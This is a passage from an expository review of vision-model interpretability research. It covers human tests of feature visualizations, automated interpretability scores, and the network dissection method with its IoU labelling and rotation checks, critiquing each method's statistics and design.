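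The first experiment also tested the common suspicion that articles on feature visualization show only the most attractive units. Nine of the 45 channels were hand-picked, most of them from a gallery in *Feature Visualization*, and the others were chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant for optimized images (p = 0.18) or for photographs (p = 0.59). It was significant when Borowski and colleagues analysed both conditions together (p = 0.035). Nine hand-picked channels and ten participants are too few to dismiss the suspicion, and later work found much larger differences between units than this comparison suggests.

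### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimized images help people identify which part of a photograph matters to a unit's activation. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two versions of each, covering part of the photograph with a plain square 40% as wide as the image. In one version, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the version with the higher activation. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, they should pick the version in which the head is still visible.

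Five groups of 50 crowd workers judged 18 GoogLeNet channels, four with different kinds of reference images and one with none. Workers who saw optimized images were right on about 68% of trials. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch were right on 66% to 67%. Workers without references were right on 60%. The groups with references did significantly better than the group without them, but did not differ significantly from each other.

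The 60% shows that people can often guess the answer from the photograph itself. Networks tend to respond to the main object, so people can reasonably guess that covering it reduces a unit's response more than covering the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that always choosing the version that hides less of the main object would score 63%, as would choosing the version in which the square covers the plainer area. The main-object rule reached 70% when they combined three people's judgments by majority vote. That is higher than any group of crowd workers scored, though pooled judgments have an advantage over individual ones. With b at 60%, a score of 68% gives a k of 20%, which means the optimized images provided the answer on about one trial in five.

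Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result, because the two lead researchers, who had designed the task, beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 points. The task may be part of the reason, since such a large square cannot separate an eye from the head around it. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two versions differed more in activation. Optimized images might therefore still help with finer distinctions. However, they were supposed to isolate the cause better than photographs at the scale of a head or a wheel, and the experiment showed no sign that they do.

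### Larger models and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether newer models are easier to understand. There was reason to hope they would be, because features have less need to share units when a model has more of them, and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The study compared nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. The study covered 767 randomly chosen units and collected more than 130,000 answers from crowd workers, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

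With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every model. Scores did not improve with more weights or more training data, and they were slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. People also scored higher with photographs than with optimized images in all seven models for which the researchers made both. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had adjusted the settings for every unit and kept only optimized images that activated it at least as strongly as any photograph. Optimized images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, which fits the view that such patterns are partly why optimized images are hard to read.

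All of these experiments used the 2017 recipe or a variant of it. They don't show how well people would do with images from MACO, VITAL or EnergyDPS alone, so they leave open whether any optimized image can match photographs.

The earlier queries came from the two ends of the activation range. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, for example, the strongly activating query was always among the top 110 of 50,000 photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test on two ResNet-50 models with less extreme queries but the same references. They first drew the strong query from the 99th percentile of activations, where nearly 13,000 of the 1.28 million images in the collection still activate the unit more. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were optimized images. With photographs, scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.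 The units that were easiest with the extreme queries were not reliably the easiest with the harder ones.

People could not extend what they had learned from the most extreme images even to those in the top few percent. This may be the most important result for anyone who wants to describe a unit from its top images, because saying that a unit responds to lamps and little else is a claim about all photographs.

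The fall may have occurred because people misunderstood the unit, or because the unit responds to something different at moderate activations, as in the earlier example where the strongest images showed a tennis ball and weaker ones a tennis court. On the second possibility, Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the activations of the units they inspected have a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This is some evidence against a sudden change in what the units respond to, but responses to several concepts can also add up to a smooth curve. In either case, the top images are a poor guide to the unit's ordinary behaviour.

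### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore automated the forced-choice test using DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

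For each query q, the program computes its average similarity to the strongly activating references, s₊(q), and to the weakly activating ones, s₋(q). The difference is

d(q) = s₊(q) − s₋(q)

Suppose the strong query has similarities of 0.60 and 0.40 to the two groups, and the weak query has 0.35 and 0.50. Then d is 0.20 for the strong query and −0.15 for the weak one, so the strong query leads by 0.35. The program multiplies this lead by a constant and applies the logistic function to estimate the chance of answering correctly. A lead of zero gives 50%, and larger leads give probabilities closer to 100%. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this estimate over 20 trials with different images. The researchers fitted only the constant to human answers, using 5% of the units from the 2023 study.

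The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 for individual units, about as high as the noise in the human data allows, and 0.98 for model averages. The researchers then used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested 236 people on them. The predicted scores averaged 0.99 for the easiest units and about 0.6 for the hardest, and people's accuracy was close to that.

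The channels from the gallery in *Feature Visualization* were only slightly easier to understand than random ones. But someone who selects units by this score could fill an article with examples that people understand almost perfectly, or with examples from the same network that people barely understand. A few good examples therefore give almost no information about a network as a whole.

Zimmermann and colleagues then computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units were about equally clear in every model, and the averages differed mainly because some models had more units with scores near chance. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower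 average scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

The same pattern appeared within a single model during training. In a ResNet-50, the average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, with random weights, the score was above chance, apparently because many units happened to respond to colour. A high score can therefore mean that a unit is simple, and does not show that the unit has learned anything useful.

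The score also has the limits of the test it imitates. The main results use queries from the extremes, although the researchers also computed a version with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles. They warn that if developers train models to score well, the models may do so but remain hard for people to understand.

### Right answers by elimination

After Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, a few participants said that comparing the weakly and strongly activating references had been a crucial clue because it let them answer by exclusion. If one query clearly belonged with the weakly activating images, they could choose the other. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. Someone could then reject a query showing corn without knowing what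 the unit does respond to.

To measure how much this matters, Colin and colleagues repeated the test on two models from the 2023 study. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the activation range, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These should give people almost no information about what excites the unit. People were still right on 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for the transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above 50%.

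The baseline therefore differs between models, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues calculated that ViT-B/32 was 27 points and ResNet-50 23 points above their respective baselines, which reverses the ranking.

However, the reversal depends on subtracting the baseline. The formula for k, which accounts for a higher baseline leaving less room for improvement, gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. The safer conclusion is that a three-point lead in the raw scores is not evidence that one model is easier to understand than the other.

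When people say that an image explains a unit, they don't usually mean that it helps them eliminate what the unit ignores, though knowing what a unit ignores is arguably part of knowing the unit. The automated score has the same flaw, because it counts a query's dissimilarity to the weak references as heavily as its similarity to the strong ones. The flaw matters less for Borowski and colleagues' main comparison, because participants could use elimination with both photographs and optimized images, and photographs beat optimized images even when there were no weak references.

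### Where does it fire, and what is it?

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. In both, participants see an optimized image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heat map for each photograph showing where the feature is active. The features are entries from sparse autoencoders rather than the models' own units.

In the localizability task, participants see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is active. The score depends on how the heat map's value at that point ranks among all the values in the photograph. Because some features are active in a small spot and others across half the image, the score is rescaled so that a point with average activity gets 0.5, the lowest point gets 0 and the highest gets 1. For example, if the average is higher than 70% of the heat map's values and a participant clicks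 on a point higher than 85% of them, the click ranks halfway between the average and the top, so it scores 0.75.

Random clicks would not usually average 0.5, the score that Colin and colleagues treat as chance. In this example they would average 0.40, because most of the photograph is below the average. A more serious concern is that people tend to click on the main object rather than at random, and the study selected features that matter for classifying the photograph, which will often be active there. The occlusion experiment showed how well people can do with such a habit without seeing any references. Colin and colleagues report no scores from people who clicked without seeing references, so it is unclear how much of a score of 0.8 reflects what participants learned.

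In the semanticity task, participants describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The study scores the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and the most active patches of the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong features have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity, measured with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

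The study covered six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from images labelled by category. The other four are foundation models, which learn from large collections without category labels and serve as a basis for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. The analysis used about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The table shows the median scores, with localizability as a percentage.

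| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are of similar size, on all three measures of understanding. This result held up fairly well in further checks. When the researchers rescored the clicks with heat maps from a different method, ViT-B still came first, although ViT-S fell behind CLIP and DINOv3. However, the setting may favour the two supervised models. All the photographs came from ImageNet, and a model trained to tell object categories apart is likely to have features that match objects people can point to and name.

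People were more confident about DINOv2's features than about those of any other model, yet DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues also show individual features that participants named confidently but inaccurately, meaning that CLIP scored the description as a poor match for the photographs. That score is only indirect evidence about the feature. CLIP can also give a wrong description a high score. If a feature responds to fur and a participant writes "dog", the score may well be high because the patches do show dogs.

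In the 2023 study, people's more confident answers were more often correct for almost all models when the references were photographs, but for at most two models when the references were optimized images. People who feel certain about what an optimized image shows therefore have an independent reason not to count that feeling as evidence.

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that could explain why some models' features are easier to understand. Features that were active in small, confined areas were easier, with correlations across the six models of 0.91 for localizability and 0.99 for plausibility. This is probably because a small active area shows the participant where to look. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on individual units in 2023 and found no reliable relationship, so the pattern may hold for models' averages without helping to predict which units within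 a model are easy to understand.

They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs its tasks, but the data don't support so firm a conclusion. Interpretability's correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, similar to the result for the automated score over 835 models. A correlation of this size is not statistically significant with only six models, but that doesn't show that there is no correlation.

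### Designing a test

These studies contain most of what is needed to design a good test of a unit or of a method for explaining units. It is best to choose units at random and to describe in the report the population they came from. Zimmermann and colleagues first drew a layer and then a unit within it, because drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers of convolutional networks, which tend to have more units. Colin and colleagues instead drew photographs at random and took the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction for each. This is better for learning about the features that matter to the model, while drawing units at random is better for learning about units in general. A test of one particular unit should also include a few random units from the same layer, to show what score is normal.

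The number of answers needed depends on whether a study compares models or judges single units. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that about 86 units with 30 answers each would be enough to detect a difference of ten points between models. In a pilot with 80 units, Colin and colleagues found that testing more units improved the estimate of a model's average more than collecting more answers per unit. For a single unit, 30 answers give only a rough score. If the score is 80%, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 30, or about 7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 66% to 94%. Narrowing this range to 5 points either way takes about 250 answers. The answers should cover many different pairs of queries, because a single odd photograph can make a unit look easy or hard.

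No query should appear among the references, and the queries should come from the whole activation range. Even the 85th percentile, the hardest level in the 2023 study, is far above the middle. Two photographs from the middle may have almost the same activation, which makes the "correct" answer close to arbitrary. Fixing the gap between them, for example by pairing photographs from the 50th and 90th percentiles, avoids this. For units that set negative values to zero, the middle of the range may be all zeros. Borowski and colleagues avoided this by recording activations before that step.

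The test also needs several comparison groups. One group should answer without any references, to show how much people can guess from the queries alone. If the design includes weakly activating references, a second group should see those together with uninformative images in place of the strong ones, as in Colin and colleagues' control. Leaving out the weak references is simpler but makes the task harder. A third group should see top photographs, because optimized images are hardly worth computing if people learn less from them than from photographs. The clicking task also needs a group without references.

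Online participants need checking, too. Zimmermann and colleagues discarded about 43% of the answers they collected in 2023 because workers had taken part more than once, failed easy questions or finished implausibly fast. Researchers should set such rules before seeing the data, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in 2021, so that they aren't tempted to exclude people who gave inconvenient answers.

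The results should include each group's score at each level of difficulty, not just one average. If people who see the reference images do well at the extremes, but in the middle of the range do no better than the group without references, they have learned only about the unit's strongest responses. A description such as "lamp detector" would then apply only to those responses, and the unit's behaviour on most photographs would still be unknown.

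## Labelling a unit by network dissection

Network dissection automates the naming of units, because people often describe the same images in different words and nobody could write a description for every unit in a large network. It always gives a unit the same word for the same network and dataset, but whether that word is a good one depends on the list of concepts and the scoring rule that Bau and colleagues chose.

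### The concept list

Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled", merges five existing collections of annotated images. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, a later study that uses the same dataset, put its size at over 60,000 images. The concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
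| Object | 584 | 491 | Outlined region |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Outlined region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Individual pixels |

These counts add up to 1,376, but Broden has only 1,197 different concepts, presumably because some words name both an object and a part. People marked the objects, parts and materials by hand, while a program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

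Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored words for position such as "left" and "top", and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, pixels in a region originally marked "left front cat leg" count as "cat", "leg", and a colour such as "black".

### From an activation map to a label

Network dissection first runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map, which requires no training or gradients. It then pools the activations from all positions in all the images and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit with generally small outputs is at no disadvantage, and every unit counts as active somewhere, even one that responds to nothing in particular.

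An activation map is much coarser than the labels, so the method enlarges it to their resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring positions with weighted averages. Halfway between activations of 2 and 6, for example, the enlarged map has a value of 4. With a threshold of 5, the active region would begin three quarters of the way towards the 6. Most of the experiments use AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Its conv5 maps have 13 by 13 positions, so in an image 224 pixels wide each position corresponds to a patch about 17 pixels across. An active region on these maps is a smooth blob that can't follow the outline of a chair leg, which lowers the score of even a very good chair-leg unit.

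The method then compares the active regions with the labelled ones. For unit k and concept c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where M(x) is the region of image x in which the unit is active, L(x) is the region labelled with the concept, and the bars mean "number of pixels in". The numerator adds up the pixels that belong to both regions, and the denominator adds up those that belong to at least one. Both sums run over many images before the division, so the result is a single ratio for the dataset, not an average of one ratio per image.

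The sums leave out images that have no label in the concept's category. Many of the photographs have no texture labels, for instance, so it would be unfair to count a "chequered" unit's activity there as an error. However, the unit can then respond to anything in those photographs without lowering its score for "chequered". In one AlexNet, people described a conv4 unit as detecting windows, but dissection labelled it "chequered". The exclusion rule may be part of the reason, since the unit's responses to buildings in photographs without texture labels would not have counted against that label.

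Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. A unit can exceed this threshold for several concepts, but they label it only with the highest-scoring one, which hides the others.

Network dissection summarizes a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that appear as labels. Two lists posted online by MIT CSAIL, where the method was developed, show why the number of labelled units alone would be misleading. Both are for conv5 of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. The first, *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, comes from early in training and has ten units labelled "grass". The second, *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, comes from much later and has five. Unit 2, for example, had changed from "grass" to "tree". The number of labelled units rose only from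 88 to 99, while the number of concepts rose from 29 to 61.

### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose that the images contain 1,000,000 pixels. A unit is active on 5,000 of them, lamps cover 20,000, and 1,000 pixels belong to both regions. Together the two regions cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,000 = 24,000 pixels, so

IoU = 1,000 / 24,000 ≈ 0.042

The unit passes the threshold and may receive the label "lamp". Yet only 20% of its active area shows a lamp, and its active area covers only 5% of the lamp area.

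This is still better than chance. If the 5,000 active pixels were scattered at random, about 100 would fall on lamps, and the IoU would be 0.004. Ten times as many fall on lamps, so the unit probably has some real connection to them. But when a concept appears in only a few dozen images, a handful of them could produce such a result.

A unit can be a good detector and still score low, because the IoU also depends on how large the concept is. If every active pixel lies on the concept, the overlap is 0.5% of all pixels and the union is the concept's own share of pixels, c. The best possible score is therefore 0.005 / c, which is above 0.04 only if c is below 12.5%, so a larger concept can never become a label. A very small concept can also score too low. Even if it lies entirely inside the active region, its score is c / 0.005, which is above 0.04 only if c is more than 0.02%.

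These limits assume that the unit is active on exactly 0.5% of the pixels that count towards the score. That is true across the whole dataset, apart from small changes when the method enlarges the maps, but it may not be true for the images with a given category of label. If a unit is active on 2% of the pixels in images with texture labels, the upper limit for a texture rises from 12.5% to 50%.

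The assumption is nearly exact for colours, because almost every image has colour labels. Eleven colour names share all the pixels, so the average colour covers 9% of them, and a unit that responds only to such a colour can score at most 0.055. A perfect detector for a very common colour would get no colour label. The colour units in Bau and colleagues' examples are labelled "red", "orange" and "yellow", which probably cover less area than black, grey or brown.

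The area a concept covers can also determine which label a unit gets. If a unit's 5,000 active pixels all lie on people, and people cover 50,000 pixels, the score for "person" is 5,000 / 50,000, or 0.10. If hats cover 5,000 pixels and share 1,000 with the unit, the score for "hat" is 1,000 / 9,000, or 0.11. The unit is then labelled "hat", although 80% of its active area shows no hat. In general, the score tends to be higher for concepts that cover about as much of the images as the unit's active region does.

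Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried active regions larger and smaller than 0.5% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original study. A tighter threshold produced fewer object labels, and a looser one gave more units general labels, such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit seemed to respond to paintings and another to horses, but at looser thresholds both matched the colour brown best. The researchers chose 0.5% because a tight threshold reveals what is specific about each unit. This is reasonable, but the label then describes only the unit's strongest responses. The horse unit's moderate activations may have more to do with brown things than with horses.

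### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues had crowd workers judge the dissection labels for units in every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They compared these labels with short phrases that people had written for the same units in the 2014 study of scene networks. Raters first judged whether each phrase was valid. The researchers counted a unit as interpretable if raters agreed that its phrase was valid, and they dropped the rest. For each remaining unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, along with either the human phrase or the dissection label. They answered yes or no to whether the words described most of the highlighted patches, without knowing where the words came from.

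| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues describe the labels at conv5 as comparable to human descriptions. That seems generous, since raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of the human phrases. The 71% also excludes the 62 units for which no human phrase was valid, leaving 194. The accepted labels therefore cover about 138 of the layer's 256 units, or 54%.

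In other ways, the comparison is unfair to dissection. Units counted as interpretable if raters liked a human phrase for them, so the human phrases had an advantage. The method also had to choose from its list, while people could write anything. Only 99 of the 256 conv5 units have a label above 0.04 in the long-trained version of this network, so many of the 194 units probably had a best label below the cut-off. Raters might have accepted a larger share of the labels above it.

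Zhou and colleagues break the conv5 results down by type of unit. Raters accepted 75% of the dissection labels for units that detect objects. For units that detect scenes, they accepted 86% of the dissection labels and 81% of the human phrases. For textures, they accepted only 39% of the dissection labels, compared with 96% of the human phrases. The scene and texture figures are rough because there were only 21 scene units and 23 texture units, but the acceptance rate for texture labels was no higher than 58% in any other layer. Texture labels from dissection therefore deserve less trust than object labels.

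Some of the disagreements look like differences in wording, such as a unit labelled "sky" where a person wrote "blue". Others matter more, as when dissection labelled a unit "crosswalk" and a person described it as "horizontal lines". Those two descriptions lead to different predictions for a photograph of window blinds. Raters who see only the 15 strongest images can't settle this disagreement if all 15 show crosswalks, so the validation has the same weakness as forced-choice tests with extreme images.

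### Would any direction do as well?

Naming a unit makes sense only if units are more meaningful than other directions in a layer's activation space. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) concluded that they are not. They compared the images that most activate a unit with those that most activate a random direction, and each group seemed to share a theme. On this view, the meaning lies in the layer as a whole, and a unit labelled "lamp" is no more a natural part of the network than countless other directions. However, they judged the top images by eye, without any score.

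Bau and colleagues tested the claim by rotating a layer. Suppose that a layer has just two units, one that responds to lamps (L) and one that responds to wheels (W). Rotating it by 45 degrees replaces them with two new outputs:

0.71L + 0.71W and 0.71L − 0.71W

The first output mixes lamps and wheels, and the second is high for lamps and negative for wheels. The rotation loses no information, because adding the two outputs and multiplying by 0.71 gives L again. If the next layer undoes the rotation in this way, the network's predictions stay exactly the same. If random directions are as meaningful as units, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original, though perhaps different ones, whereas it should match fewer if units are special.

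Applying a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in the scene-trained AlexNet reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which had started with more detectors.

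Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer by freezing the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and retraining the later ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can thus be about as accurate whether or not its units match concepts, so accuracy can't show whether its units are worth naming.

The extended study also suggests why Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. A random direction can seem as meaningful as a unit when it is judged only by its top images. For some rotated directions, such as the best match for "head", the top images look highly consistent, but the IoU over the whole dataset is lower than for the best single unit.

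The rotation test is good evidence that units in these layers match human concepts better than random directions do, but it does not show that units are the best directions. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16, so it mixes nearly everything the layer represents. If the network stored "lamp" as an equal combination of two units, a random rotation would also destroy the match between that combination and the concept.

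Carefully chosen directions do better than random ones. Fong and Vedaldi learned a weight for each unit so that the weighted combination would outline a given concept, then compared the combination with the best single unit on held-out images. The combinations scored higher on average in every category, and up to four times as high for some colours. In conv5 of an AlexNet trained on objects, the best results required about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also notes that researchers can often find directions that encode a single feature where individual units respond to several.

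MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the results for conv4 after a full rotation. A large share of the 49 labels are the texture "grid", with scores as high as 0.17. Random directions in this layer produce "grid" so easily that finding the label on a unit is little evidence that the unit is special. Anyone who labels units in a new network can run the same comparison by rotating the layer and checking which labels still appear.

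The published tests all used AlexNets. There is less reason to expect a rotation to make such a difference in the residual stream of a transformer, where no operation treats the coordinates separately.

### Comparing networks, 2017 to 2020

Bau and colleagues used unique detectors to compare whole networks, all of them convolutional and now old. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while most object and part detectors appeared in conv5. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found a similar order in VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. Units in the last of these layers matched 51 kinds of object and 22 parts. Units two layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts, the most parts of any layer. This fits the idea that later layers assemble objects from parts, though the counts alone don't show that an object unit takes its input from the matching part units.

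In the extended study, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this count may favour large networks, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When they divided by the number of units, VGG came first. Zimmermann and colleagues later ran an automated test on 835 models that averages a score over units, and GoogLeNet came first. ResNet's ranking in the extended study reflects how many listed concepts its last layer covers, so it doesn't show that a typical ResNet unit is easy to understand.

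Bau and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and widening conv5 from 256 units to 768. Accuracy hardly changed, but many more concepts matched a unit. With 1,024 or 2,048 units, the number of concepts did not rise much further. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that only a limited number are useful for recognizing scenes.

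The training task also affected the number and kind of detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects, probably because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One network learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs, and almost none of its units matched a colour. This is reassuring for the method, since a network that receives no colour as input should develop few colour detectors.

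Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, also lowered the number of detectors considerably, while starting from different random weights made little difference. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the network easily rotate its layers as it learns, which would have much the same effect as their deliberate rotation.

A label applies to one set of weights, and further training can make it wrong. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an object-trained AlexNet on scenes, and only 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. The old and new concepts often shared a colour, texture or shape, which suggests that fine-tuning had adapted the existing detectors. Labels from a published network therefore need rechecking after fine-tuning.

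### Concepts without a unit, and units without a concept

Freiesleben finds the results of network dissection unimpressive. Even in ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit, and only a small fraction of the units match any concept. Up to 37 units share the label "airplane". Bau and colleagues' best example, a train detector, has an IoU of about 0.29, and Freiesleben notes that they never explain why an IoU of 0.04 should be enough to label a unit.

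The objection to the cut-off is sound. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off because other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports using it to compare networks, but not to conclude that a particular unit with a score of 0.042 is a lamp detector.

The complaint that even the best scores are low is weaker, because IoU is a strict measure. If 45% of a unit's active area falls on trains, and that overlap covers 45% of the total train area, the unit's IoU is only 29%. In Bau and colleagues' 2020 study, a separate network trained specifically to outline concepts averaged an IoU of only 23.4% for objects. The airplane unit in VGG-16 had an IoU of 9.0% but could tell airplanes from other objects fairly well, so a unit can be useful for recognizing whether an object is present even if it outlines the object poorly.

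The lack of a matching unit for most concepts is strong evidence against the idea that a network stores each human concept in its own unit, though it may matter less for other claims. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts a network may need, so it must use combinations of units for at least some of them. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units, so it could match at most 256 of the 1,197 concepts even if every unit had a different label. The long-trained version matched 61, about 5% of the concepts.

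A network may still represent a concept that matches none of its units. The concept may be spread over several units, or be too large or too small to reach the 0.04 threshold. Another label may also score higher on every unit that responds to it. Many of the concepts are scenes with only a few dozen images each, and telling them apart would do little to help a network trained for another purpose.

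Units without a label are just as hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit might detect something Broden doesn't include, such as the corner of a room. They also point out that a concept can be too broad for a unit. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools might cover too little of the area labelled "chair" to pass. In conv5, raters accepted a human phrase for 194 units, about twice the number that have a dissection label in the long-trained version. Many units without a label therefore probably respond to something people can recognize and name.

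One remedy is to use a longer list of concepts. For the 2020 study, the team replaced the human outlines with those drawn by the separate network. These covered 1,825 concepts, including the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects. The team also raised the active share from 0.5% to 1% and kept the cut-off at 4%, so a concept could now cover up to 25% of the pixels and still become a label. Because a program draws the outlines, this version works on any collection of photographs, and every image can count for every concept. But the outlines contain errors. If the program tends to mistake awnings for umbrellas, a unit that responds to awnings may get the label "umbrella".

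Even with the longer list, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched only 93 concepts. A concept missing from the list can also cause a unit to be mislabelled. If a unit responds to room corners, which are not listed, and a listed concept overlaps with them well enough, the unit gets that concept's name, and the score does not reveal the error. One published example, a GoogLeNet unit labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144, well above the cut-off, is active on jets and also on white ellipsoids. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that units with object labels from network dissection often miss the object or respond to other things, so even a label that easily passes the cut-off needs a separate test.

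## Checking whether the label is right

A label from network dissection can be wrong in three ways. The right concept may be missing from the list, as for a unit that responds to the corners of rooms. The label may be too broad or too narrow, such as "animal" or "poodle" for a unit that responds to dogs. Or the scoring rule may favour something other than a good match, as IoU does when it gives higher scores to concepts that cover about as much area as the unit's active region. Since 2020, most new methods have addressed the missing concepts by adding more candidate labels, but they don't establish whether the highest-scoring label is a good one.

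### Combining the concepts on the list

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Broden's outlined photographs but joined its concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, 4,000 of which show water, and water covers 20,000 pixels in all. The IoU for "water" is 4,000 / 21,000, or 0.19. If half the water is blue and only 500 of the active pixels show blue water, then "water AND NOT blue" covers 10,000 pixels and shares 3,500 with the unit, so the IoU rises to 3,500 / 11,500, or 0.30.

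There are too many possible formulas to test them all, so the method builds them up step by step. It scores the single concepts, keeps the ten best, and extends each of these with further concepts. It then keeps the ten best results and repeats the process up to a length of ten concepts. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas.

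The formulas also exposed bad labels. Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes concepts such as pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general. Another formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", makes sense only once one sees the images, which all contain vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails.

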